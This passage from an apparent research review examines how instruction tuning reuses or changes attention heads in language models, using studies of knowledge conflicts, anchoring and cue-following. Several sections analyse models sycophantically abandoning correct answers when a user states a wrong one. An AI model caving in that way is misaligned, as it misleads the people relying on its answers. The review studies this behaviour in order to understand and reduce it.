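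The tuned models repeated the false claim far less often. The rate fell from 67.5% to 26.3% in Llama, from 64.5% to 22.0% in Qwen and from 87.0% to 36.9% in Gemma. But when a longer passage elaborated the claim, for example by adding that Messi had joined the NBA, the tuned models still followed it in 88% to 99% of cases.

The researchers ranked heads by how much a small change in each head's output would shift the model between the two answers. They decided in advance to count a Jaccard index above 0.6 as high overlap and one below 0.3 as replacement.

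| Model family | Overlap in heads | Overlap in the top 50 connections |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma | 0.82 | 0.54 |

They conclude that in all three families, tuning keeps the same heads and changes their strength, which they call gating. They consider the Qwen and Gemma results for the connections ambiguous.

Qwen's overlap in heads is 0.603, just above the 0.6 threshold. This score appears to be the average for two lists of ten, one of heads that favor the prompt and one of heads that favor stored facts, with the base and tuned models sharing eight heads on one list and seven on the other. One fewer shared head would have put Qwen below the threshold, but the two models would still have shared most of these heads. With the longer passages, Qwen's top ten heads were identical before and after tuning.

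The overlap in connections depends heavily on how many top connections are compared. It is 0.67 in every family for the top ten but only 0.35 to 0.47 for the top 1,000. The choice to compare the top 50 therefore affects whether tuning seems to have preserved the connections.

To test whether the heads affect the answer, the researchers disabled the five that most favored the prompt's claim. They appear to have chosen these five separately for each model. Expressing each drop as a share of the model's original rate makes the base and tuned models easier to compare.

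| Model | Repeated the false claim | Drop after disabling five heads | Drop as a share of the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 67.5% | 31 points | 46% |
| Llama, tuned | 26.3% | 10 points | 38% |
| Qwen, base | 64.5% | 41 points | 64% |
| Qwen, tuned | 22.0% | 12 points | 55% |
| Gemma, base | 87.0% | 83 points | 95% |
| Gemma, tuned | 36.9% | 34 points | 92% |

Disabling five random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by three points or less on average. The proportional drops are similar before and after tuning, as expected if tuning reuses old heads. Disabling the base model's five heads in the tuned model would have been a more direct test.

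Pandere and colleagues put more emphasis on all 36 interventions having changed behavior in the predicted direction. They calculate the probability of this happening by chance as about 2⁻³⁶, which treats the interventions as independent coin tosses. But the six interventions on each model only strengthen or disable two small groups of heads in different ways, and three of the six models are tuned versions of the other three. The researchers also chose the heads for the direction they push the answer, so the agreement is less surprising than the calculation suggests.

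Pandere and colleagues have also not shown that changes in these heads caused the drop of 41 to 50 points. They measured each head's role on a scale from −1, where it supports only the stored fact, to +1, where it supports only the prompt. The average role moved by −0.009 in Llama, +0.003 in Qwen and −0.046 in Gemma. These shifts are tiny, and Qwen's is in the wrong direction. The scale is also a ratio, so a head's score would stay the same if its support for both the fact and the prompt doubled. The same heads matter after tuning, but feed-forward networks could be responsible for much of the new skepticism. Patching the heads' outputs between the base and tuned models could help settle this, but they leave that for future work.

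### Heads that carry a user's opinion

Tuned models sometimes abandon a correct answer because the user states a wrong one. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice science questions to look for the heads behind this behavior. They gave the model each question on its own and again with an opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and kept the questions where the opinion changed a right answer to a wrong one. Then they took one head's output at a time from the run without the opinion, substituted it into the run with the opinion, and measured how far this moved the model back toward the right answer.

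In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, two groups of heads had large effects. Heads in the later layers retrieve the answer. They also mattered when the prompt contained no opinion and the researchers changed the right answer by swapping two labels. Heads in the earlier layers mattered mainly when the prompt contained an opinion. Patching the four strongest of these early heads cut the share of questions on which the model agreed with the user from 100% to 13.5%. Most of the same heads mattered when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming it. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a largely different group of heads mattered.

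The researchers repeated the comparison on the base version of this model. The slope in the table relates the heads' effects in the tuned model to their effects in the base model. A slope of 1 means no overall change in strength.

| Heads | Shared among the top ten | Correlation | Slope | Average effect, base | Average effect, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, carrying the opinion | 7 | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
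| Late, retrieving the answer | 9 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.117 | 0.118 |

An effect of 0.116 means that patching one head closes 11.6% of the gap between the two runs. The effects of the late heads hardly changed, while those of the strongest early heads more than doubled. This supports reuse in both groups and suggests that tuning can strengthen one part of a mechanism while leaving another largely unchanged.

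The doubling is probably an overestimate. Chen, Ying and colleagues picked the ten early heads for their strength in the tuned model, and heads selected that way tend to look weaker in any other model. The slope, which covers all the early heads, suggests an increase of about a third. But selection can't be the whole explanation. In an ordinary regression, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. With a slope of 1.33 and a correlation of 0.68, the early heads' effects are about twice as spread out in the tuned model (1.33/0.68 ≈ 2).

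Only the tuned model received a chat template, which could account for some of the increase. Because a base model does not clearly represent a user, the researchers also replaced the opinion with the statement "The answer is (B)" for both models. The comparison therefore measures the effect of claims in the prompt more than deference to a person.

Other work also suggests that tuning reuses existing heads. Yang and colleagues found that heads whose output names the task are mostly in the same places before and after tuning. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes later training as adjusting a mechanism that base models already have for following cues.

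### Irrelevant numbers

Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number pulls the answer to a question toward that number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) tests this with 100 questions, each with nine numerical options and preceded by a sentence that mentions a slot machine and a low or high number. The paper looks for the connections that carry the number's influence in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the tuned versions of both.

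The base and tuned versions of each model shared 64% to 66% of their top-ranked 5% of connections. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared 66% to 71%. Tuning therefore changed the list of top connections only slightly more than switching from a low number to a high one did.

Circuits with similar connections don't always work equally well, so Owusu and colleagues also tested how well one version's circuit works in the other. They kept the circuit's signals from a prompt without the irrelevant number and replaced all other signals with those from a prompt that included it. A complete circuit should keep the model's original preference between the right answer and the irrelevant number. In the base Qwen model with low numbers, the model's own circuit preserved 92% of the difference between the two prompts, while the tuned version's circuit preserved 29%.

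The results for small circuits are erratic, which weakens that contrast as evidence against reuse. With high numbers, the tuned version's circuit worked fairly well in the base Qwen model, overshooting the difference by about 10%, while the base model's own circuit matched it almost exactly. Even with low numbers, the tuned version's high-number circuit preserved 78% of the difference, far more than its low-number circuit did.

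Averaged over all circuit sizes, circuits from the other version preserved 90% to 98.5%, about as much as a model's own circuits did. But circuits with more than a tenth of all connections make up 90% of the weight in that average. Large circuits therefore transfer well between base and tuned models, but the few most important connections may not.

### Evidence for larger changes

Studies may find reuse because they choose tasks that base models already do well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, raise this objection and test it on math problems that base models mostly got wrong, such as finding the least common multiple of two numbers. They tuned three models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on one type of problem at a time and extracted a circuit at regular intervals during training. The connections in the circuit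 changed two to three times as fast as its components. New components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers.

Part of that contrast arises because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. A head with ten important connections can therefore lose nine of them without counting as changed. The measure also adds up changes between successive checkpoints, so a connection that drops out and later returns counts twice. The same bias could help explain why Pandere and colleagues found less overlap in connections than in heads.

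The changes in connections do seem to be informative. When Wang, Hu and colleagues gave more trainable parameters to the layers where connections changed most, accuracy was 2.46% higher on average than with standard LoRA. But training on a single type of problem is very different from instruction tuning, which covers many tasks that the base model can often do already.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found that tuning can change the circuit for a task even when the model already does the task well. They tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on individual tasks, along with a general question-answering dataset, and tracked how much each connection affected the answer. Attention components changed more than feed-forward networks. Circuits generally changed less for tasks the model already did well, but on a pronoun task where accuracy started above 85%, many critical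 components were different after tuning. These components are individual weight matrices, such as a head's query weights, so the result can't be used to count new heads.

Their main distance measure doesn't distinguish replacement from reuse, because it adds up the absolute changes in every connection's effect. Suppose three connections have effects of 4, 2 and 0. If tuning doubles them all, to 8, 4 and 0, the distance is 6. If tuning instead moves the largest effect to the unused connection, giving 0, 2 and 4, the distance is 8. A large distance could therefore mean that the same connections have become much stronger.

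Chen, Chen and colleagues identified 800 important components before training and then trained only those. In an arithmetic experiment, this worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and feed-forward weights. Choosing the components from a circuit found after ordinary training worked better.

This limits how far the findings about reuse can guide practice. Pandere and colleagues argue that tools developed on a base model, such as methods for steering particular heads, should carry over to its tuned version. That may be true for intervening in a finished model, but the circuit in a base model appears to be a poor guide to which weights further training should change.

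Training for step-by-step reasoning may recruit more heads than ordinary instruction tuning. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares circuits in a small Qwen mathematics model after several kinds of training. Supervised tuning brought many heads into the circuits, mostly in the middle and later layers. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, also brought in many, while reinforcement learning with GRPO brought in far fewer. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning changes far fewer weights than supervised tuning does.

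A head that joins a circuit after tuning may have had the same function before. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines backup components, which take over part of a task when researchers disable other components. In Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, the backups in the tuned version also responded in the base version, though several did so more weakly. Most of these backups were parts of feed-forward networks, but the same could happen with heads. A weak backup that tuning strengthens would look new in a comparison that lists only the most important components.

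### How the choice of task and cut-off affects the result

To compare circuits, researchers need prompts that the base and tuned models handle similarly. Chen, Ying and colleagues used only questions suitable for both models, and Pandere and colleagues left out the chat template and studied the prediction of a single next word. These choices make the comparison fairer, but they also bias it toward finding reuse. If tuning gives heads new functions, it is most likely to do so for behaviors that base models rarely show, such as politely declining a harmful request, and for these the base model has no working circuit to compare.

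Comparing only the top few heads also biases the result toward reuse. Suppose that before tuning, three heads have effects of 10, 9 and 8 and all others have none, and that tuning then gives 20 other heads an effect of 1 each. The top three heads stay the same, so the overlap is perfect, but 43% of the total effect (20 of 47 units) now comes from heads that previously had none. A comparison of the top ten heads in a real model could miss a similar change.

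Longer lists include many weak heads or connections with nearly equal scores, and small measurement errors can reorder them. This may be one reason the overlap in connections fell at larger cut-offs in Pandere and colleagues' study.

Pandere and colleagues compared their overlaps with those of random lists. Two random lists of ten from the 672 heads in their Llama model would share 0.15 heads on average, so sharing eight is far above chance. But a tuned model starts as a copy of its base, so some overlap above chance is almost guaranteed. A more informative baseline would compare lists from two halves of the prompts in the same model, to show how much the lists differ because of noise alone.

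Researchers could also ask which heads account for the improvement from tuning, rather than for the tuned model's total performance. In the box task, LLaMA's circuit recovered almost 90% of the arithmetic models' accuracy but less than half of the accuracy that tuning had added. Repeating this calculation on instructions that the base model usually fails to follow would show more clearly whether instruction tuning relies on the old heads.

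## Do changed attention patterns cause changed behaviour?

Changed attention patterns can change behaviour. When researchers gave one version of a model the attention patterns of another, its tendency to follow misleading hints moved most of the way to the other version's level. But the two versions differed only slightly, and both had already gone through instruction tuning. In another experiment, researchers made a change in attention almost as large as it could be, and the model did not get better at the task they cared about.

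### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers disagreed about what attention weights explain long before they compared base and tuned models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, older models that read a text word by word, with a single attention layer to combine the results. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, and moving the attention to other words should change the prediction. Neither held reliably. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of deleting the word was only about 0.3. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but its prediction stayed the same when Jain and Wallace moved the attention to "was".

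Different attention weights can easily give the same output. If two words each contribute 2 to a score and a third contributes −1, the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both give 1.4. In a recurrent network, the vector for each word also contains information about the words around it, so a high weight on "was" doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies on that word. Jain and Wallace found much higher correlations in a simpler network that processes each word separately. Beyond the first layer of a transformer, each word's vector also contains information about other words, as in a recurrent network.

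Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had invented new weights separately for each text, and that no trained model had produced them. Even if other weights could give the same answer, the model's own weights may still have played a part. They also found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention, since a model made to weight all words equally classified news articles almost as well as one with learned weights (0.960 against 0.964, where 1 is perfect). On other tasks, the learned weights clearly contained useful information. When they supplied these weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, it scored 0.75 at recognising diabetes in hospital notes, compared with 0.40 for equal weights. Weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions gave only 0.50.

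Both papers are about whether attention explains a single model's predictions. To test whether instruction tuning changes behaviour by changing attention, researchers need to run the base and tuned models on the same prompt, replace one model's attention patterns with the other's, and leave the rest of the computation alone. If attention is the cause, the altered model should behave more like the other one, and similar replacements elsewhere in the network should have much less effect.

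In Ren and Wang's word-repetition experiments, more attention to a word's earlier occurrences was correlated with a larger benefit from repetition in base models, but only weakly in tuned models. They conclude that this attention "directly drives" the benefit in base models, but a correlation can't establish that, and they did not change the attention to test it.

### Measuring how a model follows a cue

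*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) reports an experiment of the required kind. The experiment uses cues, which are additions to a prompt that point to one answer of a multiple-choice question without giving real evidence for it. The simplest is a hint such as "I think the answer is B." The main tests also use an invented earlier turn in which the model chose the wrong option, an irrelevant fact about that option, and an example that shows the same question with a wrong answer.

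The researchers measure the effect of a cue in two ways. The caving rate is the share of questions on which the model switches to the cued wrong option, out of those it answers correctly without the cue. Susceptibility also counts shifts too small to change the answer:

susceptibility = p(cued option | prompt with cue) − p(cued option | prompt without cue)

Suppose a cue raises the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.40, while the right answer keeps a probability of 0.55. The susceptibility is 0.30, but the model still ranks the right answer above B.

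### A few heads carry most of the effect

Gupta, Zhang and Jin used activation patching to find the heads involved. On questions where a cue had changed a right answer to a wrong one, they replaced one head's output at a time, at the last token, with its output on the prompt without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many answers this corrected, then patched the top eight together. In tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this corrected 69% to 92% of the changed answers across the four kinds of cue. Patching random sets of eight heads corrected at most 8%.

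The four cues act largely through the same heads. When the researchers selected heads without using one kind of cue, patching those heads still corrected 60% to 98% of the errors that cue caused in the two models they tested. The result does not extend to every model or task. In Qwen-2.5-14B, patching eight heads corrected only 44% of the errors. When models answered open questions in their own words, patching corrected 16% of the errors in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama, where patching one random set of heads corrected almost as many.

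The researchers distinguish two kinds of head, readers and writers. Readers usually give their largest attention weight to the letter of the cued option. Patching writers corrects many answers, but writers attend mostly to other tokens. The researchers tested whether readers pass the cue to writers in only one model, Gemma-2-2b. In that model, the writers also passed on the effects of three random heads from the same layers.

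Patching a head's output replaces the combined result of its attention pattern and its value vectors. These experiments therefore show which heads affect behaviour, but not whether their attention patterns are the reason. They also don't show what training changed, since Chen, Ying and colleagues found that heads carrying a user's opinion already exist in a base model.

### Copying the base model's weights into a tuned one

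If tuning had built cue-following into the important heads, restoring their old weights should reduce it. The researchers tested this on Tulu-3-8B, a public model trained from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. In the checkpoint saved just after instruction tuning, they gave three readers, three writers or all six the base model's query and output weights. The model chose the cued option on 80% of prompts before the change and on 81% to 82% afterwards. Copying one whole attention layer from the base model, or the key and value weights that these heads share with others, made just as little difference. In Gemma-2-2b, the rate fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

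In this setup, copying just the tuned feed-forward networks of the first two layers into the base model raised the share of prompts on which it chose the cued option from 21% to 57%. Copying all the tuned weights of the first twelve layers raised it to 90%. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that tuning stores much of the ability to follow certain instructions in early feed-forward networks.

The rise in the base model probably doesn't come only from stronger cue-following. The copied weights also raised its share of correct answers on chat-format prompts without a cue, from 3% to 22% with two feed-forward networks and to 72% with twelve layers. The weights may therefore also help the model answer multiple-choice questions in this format.

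### About 200 ordinary examples are enough

The same problem affects comparisons between base and tuned models. In chat format, the base Llama-3.1-8B and Meta's tuned version could be compared on only the 40 questions that both answered correctly without a cue. The base model never caved on these and the tuned one caved on 48%, which makes it look as if tuning created the behaviour. In plain text, which both models can read, 173 questions qualified, and the base model caved on 75% of them, compared with 58% for the tuned one. Tuning significantly reduced caving in four of the six model pairs compared in plain text.

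Base models usually follow cues already, so the question is why tuned models also do so in chat format. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tuned the base Llama model for only 50 steps on about 200 general assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, the model then chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of prompts, depending on which examples were sampled. The instruction-tuned Tulu checkpoint, which had seen 939,000 examples, did so on 80%. Even tuning on 200 programming examples raised the base model's figure to between 81% and 91%.

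Patching the eight heads found earlier in Meta's tuned Llama corrected 54% to 73% of the new errors in the models tuned on general examples, and 37% to 58% in those tuned on code. A short round of instruction tuning can therefore make a model use existing heads in a new format, without any training data that reward following a hint. Hewitt and colleagues similarly found that tuning a model on poetry alone teaches it to respond to quite different requests.

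Without a cue, the briefly tuned models answered only 48% to 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the Tulu checkpoint. A model with lower confidence in its answer may be easier to mislead, so the high rates don't show that 200 examples affect the heads more strongly than full training.

### Swapping attention patterns between checkpoints

The attention swap compares two later checkpoints, one from after preference training and one from after the reinforcement learning that followed it. Susceptibility rose between these stages in 12 of 13 tests on models from the Tulu and OLMo families. The researchers chose Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B to test whether attention was responsible:

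1. Run both checkpoints on the same prompt and record the attention patterns of every head.
2. Run one of them again, but replace its patterns in six middle layers with those from the other checkpoint, which acts as the donor. The replacement covers every head in those layers and every token.
3. Let the receiving checkpoint do everything else with its own weights, including the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and all the other layers.
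4. Repeat the procedure with and without the cue to measure the new susceptibility.

The six layers lie just below the first layer that contains a reader. They are layers 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo. The result is a share of the difference between the checkpoints:

M = (S_swapped − S_receiver) / (S_donor − S_receiver)

where S is susceptibility. If the receiver's susceptibility is 0.40 and the donor's is 0.46, a swap that raises the receiver to 0.44 gives M = 0.67. A value of 1 would mean that the receiver had reached the donor's level, and 0 would mean no change.

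With hints such as "I think the answer is B", M in the two directions of the swap was 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo, and 0.72 and 0.73 for Tulu. When each checkpoint was given the other's attention patterns, its susceptibility moved toward the other's. The receiving model still answered the questions correctly when there was no cue, so the swap did not simply disrupt it.

This experiment avoids the main weakness of Jain and Wallace's because the new attention patterns come from a closely related model on the same text, and the researchers had no strength setting to adjust until the result looked right. But the effect is small. In a related test with the same kind of cue, the checkpoints differed in susceptibility by only about 0.06, so a shift of 61% to 73% of such a gap changes the probability of the cued answer by about four percentage points. The swap also used only one pair of checkpoints and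 fewer than 60 questions from each pipeline.

Instruction tuning comes before both of these stages, so the swap does not test how instruction tuning changed attention. Repeating the swap between the base model and the instruction-tuned checkpoint would test this. The prompts would have to be in plain text, because the base model answers too few questions correctly in chat format.

### The first controls failed in Tulu

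Replacing attention in any layers might bring two checkpoints closer together, so the researchers also swapped attention in other layers. They decided in advance that swapping the middle layers had to shift susceptibility more than twice as far as swapping any control set that excluded both those layers and the readers' layers. OLMo met this criterion, but Tulu did not. In Tulu, swapping either of two random sets of layers shifted susceptibility by 63% to 74% of the difference between the checkpoints, as much as swapping the middle layers did.

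Both sets happened to include layer 17, which contains Tulu's main writer. Swapping that layer alone moved 64% to 68% of the difference, and swapping it together with the six middle layers moved 88% to 89%. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model, also leaving out the writer's layer. None of these sets moved more than 30% of the difference in either direction.

The failed control therefore weakens the claim that the six middle layers are special, but not the claim that attention patterns matter, since layer 17 also affects behaviour through its attention. The researchers noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing the first results, and the second round used the same questions, so a new set of questions would be a better test. They also tried two kinds of cue that they had not used to find the heads. In the three cases where the checkpoints differed measurably, the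 middle layers accounted for 48% to 78% of the difference.

The readers, the heads that attend most visibly to the cue, were not the best place to intervene. Swapping only their layers moved OLMo about halfway toward the donor but moved Tulu away from it, by 27% to 29% of the difference. In another test, the researchers scaled the readers' attention to the cue to match the other checkpoint's. Tulu's susceptibility barely changed, and OLMo's changed by just over a third of the difference. A researcher who looked only at attention patterns might have picked these heads as the explanation for both models.

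Attention in the middle layers also affects susceptibility before any tuning. When the researchers raised those layers' attention to the cue from zero to four times its normal strength in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, susceptibility rose steadily from 0.05 to 0.23. In the base OLMo model, it rose from 0.02 to 0.34 at double strength, then fell slightly.

The paper lists 13 criteria, set in advance, that its results did not meet. Most concern the size of an effect or how specific it was to certain layers, and the main swap still moved both pairs of checkpoints in the expected direction. Listing the failures makes the result easier to trust than if the paper had reported only successful tests, although the researchers' own log is the source for when the criteria were set.

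### Separate swaps of queries, keys and values

The researchers also swapped the queries and the keys separately in the same six layers. In another test, they swapped the values but kept the receiver's own patterns. The table gives M for each swap, first with the reinforcement-trained checkpoint as the receiver and then with the preference-tuned one.

| Taken from the donor | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
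|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Queries only | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| Keys only | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.22, 0.24 |
| Values only | 0.38, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.28 |

In OLMo, the queries account for most of the effect of the full swap. In Tulu, queries and keys both contribute substantially. The effects of swapping queries and keys separately need not add up to the effect of swapping both, because each attention score is the product of a query and a key.

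Changes in the values, which determine what the heads move, also explain part of the difference between two checkpoints, even where attention patterns explain most of it. The researchers had expected M to stay below 0.3 for the value swap, but it was higher in Tulu.

A further test asked whether the change in queries depends on the question. For each middle layer, the researchers calculated the average difference between the two checkpoints' queries at the last token, and added this same vector to the receiver's query on every prompt. If the vector is δ, the score for a token with key k becomes

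(q + δ) · k = q · k + δ · k

The second term raises attention to certain tokens by an amount that doesn't depend on the original query. In Tulu, this fixed shift worked as well as swapping the queries (M was 0.50 and 0.51). Reinforcement learning seems to have made these layers generally attend more to certain kinds of text. In OLMo, the shift reproduced less than half of the effect, so more of the change there depends on the prompt.

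### How a pattern can change when the head's weights do not

The swaps used query and key vectors, not query and key weights, and these vectors also depend on what earlier layers supply.

Tuning can change where a head attends without changing the head's weights. In a simplified example, the head's query and key weights leave vectors unchanged, and the scores aren't divided by √d. The base model's representation at the last token is (1, 0), the key of the cue is (0, 2) and the key of the question is (2, 0). The cue scores 0 and the question scores 2, so the softmax gives the cue 12% of the attention. If tuning makes an earlier feed-forward network add (0, 1) at the last token, the representation becomes (1, 1), both scores are 2, and the cue gets 50%.

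Changes of this kind occur in real models. In the base Llama model, the readers' strongest attention fell on the cued letter in 40% of plain-text prompts but in almost none of the same prompts in chat format. Adding eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question raised the chat-format figure to 11%. The weights were the same in all three cases. These percentages partly reflect the answer the model is about to give, because the cued letter also appears among the options.

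Behaviour changed along with attention. In one test, adding the dialogue turns raised the share of prompts on which the base model chose the cued option from 22% to 69%. The same text without the user and assistant markers had much less effect. On 41 prompts, the base model answered correctly in both versions when there was no cue. Adding the cue changed 19 of these answers after the marked dialogue and none after the unmarked text. The researchers also took the average difference between the instruction-tuned and base models' representations at one early layer and added it to the base model as it processed the last token. The base model then chose the cued option on 87% of prompts, compared with 78% for the tuned model. Adding a random direction instead left the base model's share at 18%.

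*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) illustrates the same point in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The researchers ran a model with and without a signal inserted into its internal representations, keeping everything else the same, and mapped how attention from the last token of the prompt changed in particular heads.

Methods that read only weights, such as Wu and colleagues' lists of word pairs, can't detect a change that reaches a head through its inputs. The lists can also change without a visible effect on behaviour. Copying an entire attention layer from the base model into Tulu restored the old query and key weights of every head in that layer, yet Tulu followed cues as often as it had before the copying.

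Changes in the attention weights may still matter. The researchers restored the weights of a few heads or one layer at a time, and restoring many layers together might have had a larger effect. They also measured responses to misleading hints, and other behaviours may depend more on the weights of particular heads. But without a test of this kind, we can't conclude that a gain in word pairs for "write" or "summarize" causes better instruction following.

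### Questions whose context contradicts the model

Another study of how models use their context also suggests that the relevant signals exist before training. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to follow a passage in the prompt when it contradicts what the model remembers. They used several training methods, including supervised tuning and preference training, and disabled each head in turn to find the eight that mattered most. After either kind of training, seven of the top eight were the same as in the starting model. A task that required recalling facts from memory shared none of them.

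They also found a direction in the starting model's internal representations that separates cases where it follows the passage from cases where it uses its memory. Adding this direction to those representations, at a strength that caused few side effects, reproduced 35% of the gain from preference training without changing any weights.

Subtracting the direction from the trained models greatly reduced their use of the passage. The preference-trained model followed the passage in 43% of its answers, compared with 70% after subtracting a random direction. For supervised tuning, the figures were 27% and 67%. Gupta and Gupta take this as evidence that the gains depend on the old direction. However, the starting model followed the passage about 47% of the time, so the subtraction removed more than the gains. Subtracting the direction may weaken any model's use of context, whether or not training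 strengthened that signal.

The study's results fit the idea that training can change behaviour by strengthening signals that existing heads already use. The study doesn't test attention patterns, because disabling a head and adding a direction affect more than attention. Its starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the shared heads may come from that stage rather than from the original training.

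### Large changes in attention with little benefit

Models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, and researchers sometimes use attention to judge whether this is happening. If attention shifts when the examples change, the model seems to be using their content. In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) tested what happens when training directly rewards this shift.

They gave Llama-2-7B two versions of each prompt, one with correct examples and one with the answers shuffled. For each head in layers 8 to 16, they measured the distance between the two rows of attention weights at the last token:

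distance = √Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where a is the row for the correct examples and b is the row for the shuffled ones. The largest possible value is √2, or about 1.414, which occurs when each row puts all its weight on a single token and the two tokens differ. It makes no difference which tokens these are. A head that switches from one comma to another gets the same score as one that switches from one answer to another.

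He and Hu then tuned the model on ordinary instruction data, with and without an extra reward for a large average distance. To see whether the model learned from the examples, they measured how much more accurate it was with the correct ones than with the shuffled ones. They used a main test of multiple-choice questions and a second test with arbitrary labels for two categories, where only the examples show which label means what.

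| | Ordinary tuning | Tuning that rewards attention shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention distance | 0.500 | 1.413 |
| Accuracy gain from correct examples, main test | 3.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Accuracy gain from correct examples, arbitrary labels | 18.8 points | 35.2 points |
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 37.5% | 27.9% |

The reward nearly tripled the attention distance, but correct examples did not help the model on the main test, and its general knowledge score fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. The most attended token was one of the example answers in 58% of cases before tuning, but only 26% after the rewarded training, when the heads attended more to punctuation and other parts of the examples.

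This is good evidence that a large change in attention need not be useful, but weaker evidence that sensitive attention and learning from examples are separate. On the main test, even the ordinarily tuned model gained only 3.5 points from correct examples, which is within the margin of error, so the reward had little learning to strengthen or damage. On the test with arbitrary labels, where models clearly used the examples, the model with the most sensitive attention benefited most. He and Hu use that test to show that their models could still learn from examples, but the result also complicates their main conclusion.

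Some of the attention figures are also inconsistent. The largest weight in a row reportedly averaged 0.94 after the rewarded training. The sum of a row's squared weights can't exceed its largest weight, so the average squared distance between two such rows is at most 1.88 and the average distance at most 1.37, below the reported 1.413. The reported distance for layers 12 to 20 is 1.418, which is above √2, the maximum possible distance between two rows. Attention clearly changed a great deal, but the exact values are unreliable.

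### Training a model to ignore cues

If attention to a misleading cue helps to cause an error, reducing that attention should make the error less common. In Gemma-2-2b, multiplying attention to the cue by 0.1 and then rescaling each row of attention weights to sum to one lowered the share of questions on which the model chose the cued wrong option from 84% to 31%. Without any cue, the share was 14%. The change also weakened the cue's influence when it named the right option, removing about three quarters of the accuracy that the cue had added.

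Consistency training has the same drawback. It trains a model to respond to a prompt the same way with and without a cue. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four versions on the same questions. The first makes the model's written answers match, the second its internal representations, and the third each head's attention over the question. The fourth uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the cued option equally often with and without the cue. The table shows how often a hint toward a wrong option changed a right answer.

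| Training | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 56% |
| Matching answers | 12% | 35% |
| Matching representations | 24% | 24% |
| Matching attention | 26% | 27% |
| Matching rates | 9% | 4% |

Training the model to match attention patterns roughly halved its errors, even though the training did not indicate which answer was right. This supports the idea that attention affects behaviour, but the training could also update the value weights, so the attention patterns may not explain the whole improvement.

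None of the methods taught the models to judge whether a hint was right. The researchers took questions that a model got wrong without a hint, then added a hint toward either the right option or another wrong one. After training, both kinds of hint lost about the same amount of influence. This is unsurprising, since a model can fully meet the goal of all four methods by ignoring every hint.

The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. The training data always placed it before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, matching attention or representations removed less than a tenth of the errors. The models seem to have learned to discount hints placed before the question, more than to recognise hints in general.

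The heads that carry cues kept their role after training. Patching them corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. To locate the improvement, Gupta and colleagues copied the attention weights of one block of layers at a time from the trained model into the original. For the methods that match attention or representations, copying either of the two blocks below the cue-carrying heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement. Copying the layers above those heads reproduced at most 8%.

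Changes in the attention of Gemma's early readers fit this. With the same two methods, their attention to the hint fell by about a fifth on questions where training had corrected the answer, and by 2% or less where the hint still worked. These figures are correlations, but together with the copied weights they suggest that training changed the heads' attention partly by changing the input they received from earlier layers.
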